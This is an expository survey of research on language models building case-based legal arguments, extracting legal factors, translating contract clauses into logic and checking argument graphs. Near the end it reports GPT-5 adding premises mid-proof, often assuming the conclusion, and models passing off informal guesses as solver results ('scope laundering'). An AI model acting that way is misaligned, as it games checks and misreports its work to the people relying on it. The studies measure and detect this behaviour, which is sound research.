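Language models usually follow the form of an argument scheme but not all of its rules. When researchers gave models cases already coded as lists of factors, the models wrote three-ply arguments and mostly cited factors that were in the cases. But they left out many others, and most kept arguing when the cases had no factors in common, although their instructions said to stop. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. On formal argument problems without legal content, a 2026 model did far better than a 2025 model from the same company.

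Experiments of this kind skip the step of finding the factors in a court's opinion, which is hard in practice. Because the factors are given, the right answer is known exactly, and a bad search or an ambiguous opinion can't explain a wrong one.

### Replacing the program with a prompt

HYPO and CATO needed experts to code the cases and program the argument moves. Morgan Gray, Li Zhang and Kevin Ashley tried to replace the programming with a prompt. Pitt Law lists their paper, *Generating Case-Based Legal Arguments with LLMs*, as a contribution to a March 2025 symposium in Munich. They described the HYPO-style scheme in the prompt, had language models fill it in, and had people evaluate the results. They concluded that language models could feasibly produce basic arguments from precedent this way.

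The same three researchers and Jaromir Savelka soon described that pilot more cautiously in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*. Zhang and colleagues write that the models' arguments were coherent in structure, but that their facts and adherence to the instructions could be problematic.

Ashley, who built HYPO, calls programs of its kind "passé" in *Employing LLMs and GenAI to Model Case-based Legal Argumentation* (2026), but argues that their argument schemes can still guide prompts and systems that combine such programs with language models. HYPO could not give a case a factor missing from its record. A language model can, and a prompt only makes the error less likely, so someone has to measure how often it happens.

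### Ninety synthetic disputes

Zhang and colleagues generated 90 sets of trade secret cases, each with a current dispute and two precedents. Each case was a list of factors, usually 11 to 13, drawn from CATO's 26. The prompt contained the three-ply scheme, some background on trade secret law, the three lists, and an instruction to output a fixed phrase and stop if the cases shared no factors that could support an analogy.

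The 90 sets were divided into three tests of 30 each. In the standard test, the first precedent favoured the plaintiff and the second the defendant. In the swapped test, the order was reversed, and the model had to work out from the outcomes which precedent each side should cite. In the impossible test, the current dispute shared no factor with either precedent, so the correct response was to stop.

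Another model, GPT-4.1, then read each argument and listed the factors it attributed to each case. A program compared these lists with the originals and calculated two scores:

- Factor accuracy = 1 − (false attributions ÷ all factors in the three cases)
- Factor use = correct attributions ÷ all factors in the three cases

Zhang and colleagues use "hallucination" for a false attribution, a claim that a case contains a factor it lacks. If the three cases have 36 factors in total, and an argument cites 27 of them correctly and adds two false ones, its accuracy is 94% and its use is 75%.

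The researchers ran the models in May 2025. The table gives their release dates and orders them by factor use in the standard test.

| Model | Released | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, swapped | Accuracy, impossible | Use, standard | Use, swapped | Stopped when impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 99.6% | 97.4% | 99.2% | 85% | 77% | 87% |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 96.4% | 97.8% | 91.6% | 78% | 75% | 3% |
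| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | January 2025 | 91.4% | 90.3% | 88.9% | 73% | 70% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 96.5% | 97.2% | 86.7% | 69% | 64% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 92.4% | 93.5% | 84.9% | 65% | 61% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | March 2025 | 91.7% | 90.8% | 90.1% | 61% | 53% | 57% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 97.0% | 98.2% | 94.4% | 54% | 51% | 50% |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 97.0% | 96.8% | 88.4% | 42% | 50% | 0% |

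Even at 92% accuracy, a model makes roughly three false attributions per argument, because each set contains about 36 factors. At 99.6% accuracy, GPT-4o makes about one in every seven or eight arguments. In one of these errors, it stated that the current dispute and a precedent both had F21 (defendant knew the information was confidential), when the precedent did not.

The score also favors models that cite few factors, because it divides false attributions by the number of factors available, not the number cited. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout had almost the same accuracy in the standard test, but GPT-4o mini cited far fewer factors, so about 7% of its attributions were false, compared with about 5% of Scout's. The score doesn't count false claims that a case *lacks* a factor, although lawyers often make such claims when they distinguish a precedent.

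Low factor use can weaken an argument. In one case, Llama 3 8B could have strengthened the plaintiff's analogy by mentioning that a former employee had brought development materials to the defendant (F7) in both the current dispute and the precedent, but it didn't. Its rebuttal left out that outsiders had to keep the secret (F12) in the current dispute but not in the defendant's precedent. HYPO would have found both points by comparing the lists of factors. A perfect score isn't necessary, however, because the scheme has no step for some factors, such as one that favors the defendant and appears only in the precedent the plaintiff cites.

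### How an argument can be wrong when every factor is right

The invented Case A from the earlier sections shows how this happens. The plaintiff won Case A with a nondisclosure agreement (F4) and a defendant who knew the information was confidential (F21), although others could reverse-engineer it (F16). Suppose a new dispute contains only security measures (F6) and disclosure in negotiations (F1). A model could write:

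"In Case A, the defendant had signed a nondisclosure agreement and knew the information was confidential, and the plaintiff won. Here the plaintiff took security measures. As in Case A, the plaintiff should win."

The argument assigns each factor to the right case and states the outcome of Case A correctly, so it scores 100% for accuracy. But the two cases share no factor. The court in Case A never considered security measures or disclosure in negotiations, so its decision doesn't help to weigh one against the other. The error is in the phrase "as in Case A", which a check of individual facts misses because it has nothing to compare the phrase with.

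GPT-4o made this kind of mistake in one of the four impossible sets where it failed to stop. It argued that invasive techniques (F22) and deception (F26), which were both present in the current dispute, helped the plaintiff, but no precedent in the set connected them to a result.

Other models invented common factors where there were none. DeepSeek's reasoning text included the instruction to stop if there were no common factors, but its argument then claimed that the current dispute and the first precedent shared F6 and F21. The three models that never stopped had accuracy scores of 85% to 88% in this test, or roughly four to five false attributions per argument. Zhang and colleagues write that when models failed to abstain, their arguments contained no false factors, but the paper's scores and the DeepSeek example contradict this as a general statement.

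"Impossible" also depends on HYPO's requirement that a precedent share factors with the dispute. In the paper's simplified illustration, the current dispute has only two plaintiff's factors, and the plaintiff won the first precedent even though it had only two defendant's factors. Under Horty's result model, that precedent would force a decision for the plaintiff, because the new plaintiff's position is stronger in every respect. Cases this one-sided would rarely occur among lists of 11 to 13 factors, so the problem probably didn't affect the scores. But the test measures whether a model follows a stated rule, and a lawyer might sometimes find an argument that the rule excludes.

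### A second model as gatekeeper

Zhang and Ashley (2025), in *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion*, tried to improve these results by having models review each other's work. One model drafts a ply. A second, the Factor Analyst, compares the draft with the factor lists, reports unsupported factors and can end the process by writing "TERMINATE". A third, the Argument Polisher, checks whether the draft uses the available factors and suggests clearer or more persuasive wording. The first model may revise the draft once, and the other two then review it again.

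Each ply therefore takes three to six model calls, and a full argument takes 9 to 18. The researchers compared this "reflective" method with three simpler ones. The first was a single model with an ordinary prompt. The second was a single model instructed to reason step by step, avoid inventing factors, use as many real ones as possible and stop if no argument was possible. In the third, two models argued as plaintiff and defendant without reviewers.

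They tested four models from the earlier study on 270 new sets of cases, with four to six factors per case. A third of the sets allowed an argument, and a third had no shared factors. In the remaining third, which they call mismatched, the precedent assigned to each side had been decided for the opposing side, and the models were again supposed to stop.

| Model | Mismatched: stricter prompt | Mismatched: reflective method | No shared factors: stricter prompt | No shared factors: reflective method |
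|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 73% | 0% | 13% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 92% | 18% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9% | 88% | 11% | 88% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2% | 92% | 0% | 42% |

The percentages measure how often each system correctly stopped. The two methods not shown never exceeded 7%. The reviewers helped, but with three of the four models they still missed most of the sets with no shared factors.

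In one of these sets, the current dispute contained F6, F15, F18 and F20. GPT-4o mini with the stricter prompt listed F10 and F27 as factors the dispute shared with the defendant's precedent. The reflective version stopped and gave the correct reason, which was that the dispute and the precedent shared no factors.

The other gains were smaller. Where no argument was possible, the reflective method raised GPT-4o's factor accuracy from 88% with the ordinary prompt to 95%, and GPT-4o mini's from 78% to 92%. For Maverick, the debate without reviewers did slightly better than the reflective method (98% against 96%). Where an argument was possible, accuracy was above 98% with every method. Factor use in those sets rose by 12 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and by 1 to 6 points for the others.

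A gatekeeper can also refuse to argue cases that are arguable, and none of the three scores measures this directly. Factor use gives a rough upper limit, since a needless refusal cites no factors. The reflective method scored 89% to 97% on arguable cases, so if the researchers counted such refusals as zero, at most about 3% to 11% of its responses to those cases were needless refusals.

Like the Argument Polisher, the Factor Analyst is a language model that reads two texts and outputs an assessment. It doesn't perform a formal check, despite its name. The only formal step is the comparison of factor lists when the researchers score the finished arguments, and it relies on GPT-4.1 to extract the factors first. The comparison doesn't affect whether the system outputs an argument.

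The cases were already lists, so a few lines of ordinary code could have checked whether two of them shared any factors and who won the precedent. Under the experiment's rules, that code would have stopped correctly every time, while the reflective version of GPT-4o failed to stop in 78 of the 90 sets with no shared factors. A model is more useful for judging what such code can't, such as whether the wording of an argument overstates a similarity.

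GPT-4o's results also differed between the two studies. It stopped in 87% of the impossible sets in the first study, but when used alone in the second, it stopped in none of the comparable sets, even with the stricter prompt. The studies used different prompts, stop signals and factor-list lengths. Abstention here therefore seems to depend at least as much on the set-up as on the model, and neither figure should be treated as GPT-4o's general abstention rate.

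Factor use, by contrast, rose from the first study to the second. When each model worked alone with an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o mini's use of the factors rose from 42% to 77%, and Maverick's from 54% to 93%. The cases in the second study had fewer than half as many factors, and the models could write up to 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments) instead of 500. The longer factor lists and lower token limit may therefore explain some of the omissions in the first study.

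### Which differences matter?

*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* tests whether models can list the distinctions between two cases and then use CATO's factor hierarchy to judge which ones the other side can play down.

Zhang and colleagues turned CATO's account of emphasising and playing down distinctions into exact rules. Each link in the factor hierarchy is strong or weak. A factor with only a weak path to a concern (an abstract factor) gives it no effective support if an opposing factor in the same case has a strong path to that concern. A side can emphasise a distinction if the other case has no effective support for the same party on some concern above that distinction in the hierarchy. The opponent can play it down if the other case has a different factor that gives such support. A distinction is significant if a side can emphasise it and the opponent cannot play it down.

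In the paper's example, the defendant won a precedent in which the plaintiff had taken no security measures (F19). The current plaintiff also took none and had waived confidentiality (F23), but the defendant knew the information was confidential (F21). F21 is the only distinction that helps the plaintiff. It is significant because it supports the concern that the defendant had notice of confidentiality, and nothing in the precedent helped the earlier plaintiff on that point.

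The models had three tasks: list all distinctions, judge a single distinction, and list all the significant distinctions. Each task used 253 pairs of four-factor cases. Lists had to match a conventional program's answer exactly. For the two harder tasks, the prompt included the rules and the whole hierarchy.

| Model | Version | List all distinctions | Judge one distinction | List all significant distinctions |
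|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 100% | 92% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 preview | 100% | 86% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | July 2025 | 100% | 79% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 100% | 77% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | May 2025 preview | 100% | 65% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | July 2025 | 100% | 30% | 0% |

These models scored perfectly on the first task, which shows that they could compare short lists reliably. That makes it less likely that models of this generation would claim shared factors where there are none, although the study did not ask them to write arguments or to stop.

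The last column is harder to explain. Errors add up when a model has to judge several distinctions, but GPT-5's score fell further than this would predict. Two four-factor cases can have at most eight distinctions. If GPT-5 judged each correctly 92% of the time and its errors were independent, it would still get about half of the longest lists completely right. Each task used separately generated cases, so those in the last task may have been harder. GPT-5 may also have followed the rules less reliably when it had to apply them repeatedly.

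A factor can have several paths up the hierarchy, and overlooking one can reverse the answer. In one typical error, gpt-oss-120b correctly found four distinctions between two cases, including identical products (F18), which helped the plaintiff. It judged F18 significant because it found nothing in the precedent that gave the earlier plaintiff similar support. But the precedent included invasive techniques (F22), which supported the same legal issue through a different concern, so the opponent could play the distinction down.

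The paper's title refers to the finding that models generally wrote longer reasoning for wrong answers than for right ones. When judging single distinctions, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, using slightly fewer tokens for wrong answers in both of the harder tasks. Hard problems are likely to produce both long reasoning and errors, so the pattern doesn't show that long reasoning causes errors. A comparison of two versions of Qwen3 suggests that reasoning helps, since the version with reasoning scored 79% on single distinctions and the version without it scored 30%.

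### Do newer models reason better about attacks and exceptions?

The best recent evidence comes from a test with no legal content. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,440 problems in ASPIC+ to test defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion.

In one of the twelve kinds of task, the model must label claims as justified, overruled or undecided. In another, it must find every point where the support for a failed claim breaks down and name the type of attack. In six, it must change the problem, for example by adding rules or preferences that defeat one claim and rescue another.

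PyArg, a conventional program, formally checks the answers. If a model proposes new rules, PyArg adds them and recomputes which claims stand, so any solution that works and isn't too long is accepted. Deveci and colleagues checked the stored results against a second, independently written program, and the two agreed on the status of every claim.

The problems have 15 levels of increasing structural complexity, such as longer chains of rules and more interacting attacks. They use two ways of comparing conflicting arguments, by their last rules or by their weakest parts. The table gives the share of problems each model solved completely at its best reasoning setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS 120B date from 2025, and the others from 2026.

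| Model | All problems | Levels 1–5 | Levels 11–15 | Last-rule comparison | Weakest-part comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82% | 88% | 77% | 93% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 63% | 77% | 50% | 71% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45% | 58% | 35% | 51% | 39% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 39% | 59% | 26% | 50% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 35% | 54% | 21% | 44% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | 49% | 23% | 44% | 25% |
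| GPT-OSS 120B | 29% | 45% | 16% | 35% | 23% |

Long chains of dependent steps are now much less of an obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by more than half from the first five levels to the last five, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell by about an eighth. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best with the last-rule comparison, which some researchers consider the right one for law.

Models often get most of an answer right but not all of it. When labelling claims, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 90% with partial credit but solved only 34% of the problems completely. In a sample of 20 model settings, 83% of the failed answers to analysis tasks contained at least one wrong judgment, and only 6 of 11,671 were correct answers in the wrong layout. In the labelling task, errors were more common for claims that depended on long derivations and for claims that should have been labelled "undecided". Both kinds of error matter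 in legal argument, where one unanswered attack can defeat a whole chain and an unresolved conflict calls for a warning instead of a confident answer.

The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, still had trouble explaining why an argument fails. It gave a complete diagnosis in only 58% of those problems, although its partial-credit score was 94%. Its score for building counterarguments also fell from 87% to 60% when it could add strict rules as well as defeasible ones. Strict rules make shorter solutions possible, and the test rejects answers more than twice as long as the shortest known solution, so the tighter length limit may explain some of the drop.

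Deveci and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on such problems by rewarding answers that the program accepted. Its score on new problems rose from 20% to 53%. It improved much more on tasks that involve changing a problem (from 24% to 80%) than on analysis tasks (from 16% to 27%). A model can apparently become good at producing winning arguments without becoming nearly as good at judging which arguments win.

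These results don't establish how well new models would handle the legal tasks. *ArgGYM* leaves out Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's proprietary models, and almost all its problems use symbols. Models that did well on it also tended to do well on some everyday-language tests of defeasible reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.82 for one of them (1 would mean the same ranking). On another, they tended to do somewhat worse, with a correlation of −0.38. The improvement since 2025 makes it likely that newer models would find more of the significant distinctions, but only rerunning the test on finding those distinctions could confirm it. *ArgGYM* is even less informative about abstention, because none of its twelve tasks requires a model to decline to argue.

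## Can legal texts be turned reliably into factors, rules and argument graphs?

Language models can do much of the work of turning legal texts into factors, rules and argument graphs, but they still make mistakes. Someone has to find these mistakes because formal models don't check their input.

A language model could confuse two similar trade secret factors. F16 applies if others could learn the secret by taking the product apart, and F25 applies if the defendant did so. Suppose an opinion says only that a competitor could have learned the secret this way, and the model adds F25 to the record by mistake. The table shows the effect under Horty's reason model. In the invented Case A, the plaintiff won because of a nondisclosure agreement (F4), which is also present in the new dispute.

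| Coding | Defendant's factors in Case A | Defendant's factors in the new dispute | Does Case A force a win for the plaintiff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | F16 | F16 | Yes |
| F25 wrongly added to the new dispute | F16 | F16, F25 | No |
| Correct | F16 | F16, F25 | No |
| F25 wrongly added to Case A | F16, F25 | F16, F25 | Yes |

In the last row, the program would report that precedent requires a decision for the plaintiff, although the court in Case A never weighed a nondisclosure agreement against actual reverse engineering.

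### Finding factors in real opinions

The most direct comparison with an expert's coding is *Can GPT Alleviate the Burden of Annotation?* (Gray, Savelka and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-4 on court opinions about drug searches on US roads. Police may detain a driver for such a search only if they reasonably suspect drug trafficking. Courts look at factors such as nervous behaviour, unusual travel plans and an expensive vehicle. GPT-4 received almost the same guidelines as human annotators and labelled each sentence with one of 18 factors or "no factor".

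GPT-4 agreed with a legal expert on 80% of sentences, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.41. The 80% is less impressive than it looks, because about 90% of the labels in this material are "no factor". Comparing whole cases is more useful, since a program that argues from precedent needs a list of factors for each case. The researchers divided the number of factors on both GPT-4's list and the expert's by the number on either list, and GPT-4 scored 63%. Two lists of five factors with four in common would score 67%.

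Law students working without GPT-4 scored 73%, and students who corrected its labels scored 79%. The students said GPT-4's labels made them faster, but nobody timed their work. The samples were small, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

*The Judge Variable* (2025) reports more favourable results on a simpler task, extracting outcomes from child custody rulings. A language model chose from a closed list of answers such as "father", "mother" and "joint". It was at least as accurate as the human annotators, who often lost track of the people and earlier decisions involved. But a ruling usually states who gets custody, whereas a reader often has to infer a factor from the facts.

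Giving a model a closed list of labels also doesn't guarantee that it will stay within the list. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2026) found that GPT-5.2 produced labels outside the supplied list in 0.12% to 0.9% of test samples. Code can reject those labels, but it can't detect that a model chose F25 when F16 was correct, because both are on the list.

Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*, went further and had models draw up the list of factors themselves. A model read 50 of the drug-search opinions in batches of ten and proposed rough factors, which either a person or another model then refined. To compare these lists with one made by experts, the researchers labelled cases with each list and used two statistical methods to predict the outcomes from the labels. They scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

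| List of factors | Labelled by | Score, two prediction methods |
|---|---|---|
| Made by experts | Expert | 0.56 and 0.66 |
| Made by experts | Llama 3 | 0.52 and 0.61 |
| Made by experts | GPT-4o | 0.32 and 0.41 |
| Proposed by a model, refined by a person | Llama 3 | 0.56 and 0.46 |
| Proposed by a model, refined by a person | GPT-4o | 0.30 and 0.31 |
| Proposed and refined by models | Llama 3 | 0.24 and 0.08 |
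| Proposed and refined by models | GPT-4o | 0.36 and 0.20 |

The fully automatic lists did worst overall. With the experts' list, Llama 3's labels predicted outcomes almost as well as the expert's labels did. The test set had only about 35 cases, so small differences mean little. Good predictions also don't prove that each label is right, since an error lowers the score only if it changes a prediction.

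### Reading factors from a model's activations

Zhang and Ashley looked for the factors in language models' activations instead of in their answers. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a model produces as it processes text. In October 2026 they reported that the activations of three small open models contain information about all 26 trade secret factors.

The study used generated text to examine one factor at a time. One model wrote passages of two to four sentences in varied business settings, a second labelled them, and a third settled disagreements. This produced 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 without one. A person who checked 220 of the passages without seeing their labels agreed with the labels on 217.

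For each factor, they trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations whether a passage contained it. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random passage with the factor above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On new passages, the AUC was at least 0.998 for every factor in every model.

They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents the activations as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. The table gives the average AUC across the 26 factors when the classifier could use only some of these features, all from the middle layer they examined.

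| Features available to the classifier | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five chosen at random | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| The best one | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| The best five | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

But a classifier that used only the words and word pairs in each passage also came close to a perfect score, so the high scores don't show that the models represent the legal idea separately from its usual wording. Zhang and Ashley suggest harder passages that keep the wording but change the legal facts, for example by having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures.

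In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature was the best single feature for both F16 and F25, so it may respond to reverse engineering in general. Confusing the two factors would barely lower the test score, because passages about F16 make up only about 4% of the negative examples for F25. A classifier that couldn't tell them apart at all could still score about 0.98.

The passages are also much simpler than court opinions, which mix several factors with disputed facts and procedural history. *Computer-Assisted Creation of Boolean Search Rules for Text Classification* (2021) describes 172 real trade secret cases that legal experts have labelled with the same 26 factors. These cases would be a harder test, but finding a factor in the model's activations still would not prove that the model uses it when it writes an answer.

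### Translating contract clauses into logic

Rules are harder to translate than factors because the translation must also capture how a rule's conditions combine. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on clauses from real nondisclosure agreements. The task was to decide whether a clause guarantees a given statement (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

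In this study, a clause guarantees a statement if the clause cannot be true while the statement is false, and rules it out if the two cannot both be true. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together, can test both conditions, and the study used one called Z3.

The strict definitions often differ from a natural reading. One clause lets the recipient use information only "for the purpose for which it was disclosed". Under the strict definitions, the claim that this forbids any use beyond the purposes stated in the agreement is neutral, because the clause doesn't say that the agreement states the purpose, even though a natural reading seems to support the claim. When Wang and colleagues relabelled an existing dataset under their definitions, they changed 109 labels, 89 of them to neutral.

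They then tested five language models on 610 examples. In the table, "direct" means the model answered from the text. In the other two columns, the model first translated the clause and statement into logic. In one, the model then predicted what the solver, Z3, would conclude; in the other, the researchers ran Z3 on the translation. Always answering "neutral" would score 48%.

| Model | Direct | Model reports the result | Z3 computes the result |
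|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Wang and colleagues tested faithfulness by comparing each model's output with the result Z3 computed from the same translation. The models often output "entailment" or "contradiction" when Z3 returned "neutral". The researchers call this scope laundering, because an informal guess appears to be the result of a formal calculation. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Excluding translations that Z3 could not run lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6%.

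The final answer can be correct despite a mismatch. If the translation left out a condition, a model that draws on the original clause may still answer correctly, which may be why the reported results were more accurate than Z3's. But the reader would then get a logical proof that doesn't support the answer.

The scores for Claude are uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. The paper reports an accuracy of 74.5% for Z3's results, which means that 25.5% were wrong, but its breakdown of those errors adds up to only 12%. If the breakdown is right, Z3 was more accurate than Claude's own reports.

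Z3 reduced overclaiming for every model. When the models answered directly, they called a neutral statement guaranteed in 12% to 30% of the examples, compared with 1% to 13% when they used Z3. But they also missed more real guarantees with Z3, at 5% to 27% compared with 1% to 10%. Some of the fall in overclaiming came from translations that failed to run and so produced no answer.

One kind of translation error is code that doesn't work. After three repair attempts, 28.7% of Llama's translations and 23.6% of DeepSeek's were still unusable, while all of Claude's ran. This error is easy to notice because the solver returns nothing useful.

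The other error is an invented premise, which the solver treats like any other. One clause said only that a party must return materials on request, but the translation added permissions and a rule about obligations that continue after the agreement ends.

The opposite problem was less common, at 0.7% to 4.4%. In those cases, Z3 correctly applied a condition that the model had overlooked in its own translation.

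### Building and checking argument graphs

An argument graph must show which statements support or attack which others. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) use a language model to build one. The model lists the relevant statements, picks the main conclusion and finds the statements that support or attack it, then repeats the search for each of those statements. Optional steps add unstated premises and identify undercutting attacks.

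One example is the argument that a teacher will have to pass every student because the college board wants their fees. The system adds the unstated premise that the teacher must follow the board's priorities. This makes the argument clearer, but in a legal argument such a premise would need its own authority. A program should therefore mark the premise as added, not attach it to the nearest citation.

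There may also be no single correct graph. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two research assistants counted the arguments in each of 50 legal submissions and agreed on the count for only one submission. One assistant consistently divided the text into fewer, larger arguments. They agreed moderately on the types of argument, with kappas of 0.42 to 0.49.

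Many systems use a second language model to review the graph. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) compared one such reviewer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, with ordinary code. They took complete, human-drawn argument graphs of 112 short texts and planted one of four structural errors in copies of them: a missing field, a duplicate identifier, a link to a nonexistent statement, or a circle of statements supporting each other.

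| | Ordinary code | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found in all three runs | 100% | 93% to 100%, depending on the type |
| Correct graphs flagged | 0% | 9.8% |
| Correct graphs with verdicts that changed between runs | 0% | 6.2% |
| Typical time per graph | about 1 millisecond | 2.8 seconds |

The reviewer found nearly all the errors but objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs. It objected to 13.8% of the correct graphs that contained an exception and 5.6% of those that didn't, sometimes because it mistook a premise that blocks an argument for one that supports it. Legal rules have many exceptions, such as the 60-day period for appeals against the government, so this weakness could be worse in law.

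The researchers also had the model add details to the correct graphs, including the argument scheme behind each inference, but didn't give it a list of permitted schemes. In 24 of the 112 graphs, it entered something that isn't an argument scheme, and neither the code nor the reviewer had a standard for rejecting it. With a closed list, the code could have caught every such entry.

All the planted errors in the experiment were structural, so it leaves open the harder question of whether a graph matches the meaning of the text. For example, a graph could be structurally correct but record that the defendant took the product apart when the text says only that someone could have. Bąba and Chudziak propose running exact checks first, using model review only for questions of meaning, and having people decide what remains unsettled. They have not yet tested these steps together.

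### What each safeguard can catch

| Safeguard | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Link each factor to a quoted passage | A factor with no basis in the text | A real passage that the model misread |
| Compare independent translations | Meaning that one translation added or lost | The same mistake in both |
| Test the rules on decided cases | Rules or codings that produce the wrong winner | Mistakes that leave the winner unchanged |
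| Have an expert review the result | Misreadings and unjustified assumptions | Errors that a busy reviewer overlooks |

Quotations are the easiest safeguard because code can search for them in the opinion. The search is necessary, since models sometimes change the words. *What Are the Facts?* (2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract facts from criminal court opinions, but the model occasionally altered the text, so a further step matched its output to the original. A quotation doesn't prevent a model from confusing F16 with F25, but a reader who sees "could be taken apart" next to F25 can notice the error and correct the record without reading the whole opinion.

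Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, developed a way to compare translations without a known correct answer. A language model translates a rule into logic, back into English, and into logic again, and a solver checks whether the two logical versions mean the same thing. They tested this on 227 Texas rules about traffic, hunting and fishing, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Rules that failed the solver's check had 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as those that passed, according to a separate model that compared the original wording with the English translation.

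A translation can pass this check and still be wrong, as Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge. If the first step turns "could be taken apart" into "the defendant took it apart", the English version and the second logical version will repeat the mistake, and the solver will find that the two logical versions match. Comparing the English version with the original text could expose the error, so a reviewer should see both.

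*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) found the same blind spot in general logic problems. Models first had to translate the premises and then prove a conclusion without changing them. GPT-5 added premises during the proof in 107 of 909 runs, often by simply assuming the conclusion. Comparing the premises before and after the proof revealed these additions. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the premises during the proof, but it sometimes mistranslated them at the start, which the comparison could not detect. In one problem it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores.

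Testers can check the translation independently by running the formal rules on cases with known winners and investigating every wrong result. This would expose the error about F25 only if the extra factor changed a winner. Testers may also be tempted to correct the record of a case instead of the rule. Such corrections, like the two that Al-Abdulkarim and her co-authors made, may be justified, but testers should then measure accuracy on new cases.

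Expert review can catch the widest range of errors but is also the most expensive safeguard. Wang and colleagues suggest using the solver to narrow what experts need to review. When the solver returns "neutral", it could search for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the answer, and a lawyer could then check whether they hold. For the clause about permitted uses, the lawyer would check whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. They have not tested the idea, and it would not reveal premises that the model had invented.

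### When experts disagree about what is "reasonable"

Some legal terms, which legal theorists call open-textured, have no fixed boundary. "Reasonable" is the standard example. When a legal text is translated into factors, rules or argument graphs, we can't be more certain that the translation is correct than the experts who judge it are.

In *Prose and Cons*, Abrams and Choi measured this using police stops of pedestrians in a large US city. The law requires an officer to have reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts, to make a stop. As part of a court settlement, the plaintiffs' lawyers read the officers' written explanations and decided whether each stop met that standard. They rejected one explanation in which the officer wrote only that a man was "acting suspiciously" in front of a high school. They accepted another about a group of men who had blocked a shop doorway for a long time.

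The city's lawyer independently judged 1,311 of the same stops and agreed with the other side on 87.0% of them. On the other 171, experienced lawyers read the same few sentences and reached opposite conclusions. Their opposing interests may explain some of these disagreements. The agreement is weaker than it sounds, because if each side accepted about 80% of stops, they would agree on about 68% by chance.

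A version of GPT-4.1 trained on past decisions by the plaintiffs' lawyers agreed with them on 90.1% of stops. GPT-5.2, given detailed instructions but not trained on those decisions, agreed with them on 81.5%, barely more than the roughly 80% it would have scored by accepting every stop. The trained model had learned the standard these particular lawyers applied, and might have learned a different one if trained on decisions by the city's lawyer.

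The trained model's confidence was still useful. The two sides agreed on 95.6% of the stops it was most confident about and 65.4% of those it was least confident about. The model was also 95% accurate on the 85% of stops where it was most confident, so lawyers could concentrate on the rest. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) reports that models answering questions about court opinions were similarly less certain where three human annotators agreed less.

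When experts disagree, a program could keep both codings and compute the result for each. Suppose lawyers dispute whether a plaintiff's precautions were good enough to count as security measures (F6), in a case that also has a nondisclosure agreement (F4) and a product that others could take apart (F16). Under the reason model, Case A forces a decision for the plaintiff with or without F6, so nobody needs to settle that dispute. If they instead disagree about whether the defendant took the product apart, one coding gives "forced" and the other gives "open", and the program should show the user the disputed passage.

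## What changes when a formal framework computes the conclusion?

A formal framework makes the step from arguments to verdict repeatable and shows a reader which argument to challenge, but it doesn't guarantee that the arguments are true. In the systems published so far, a language model still supplies the arguments, scores or facts used in the calculation, and accuracy improves little or not at all over asking a strong model directly.

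### Argumentative language models

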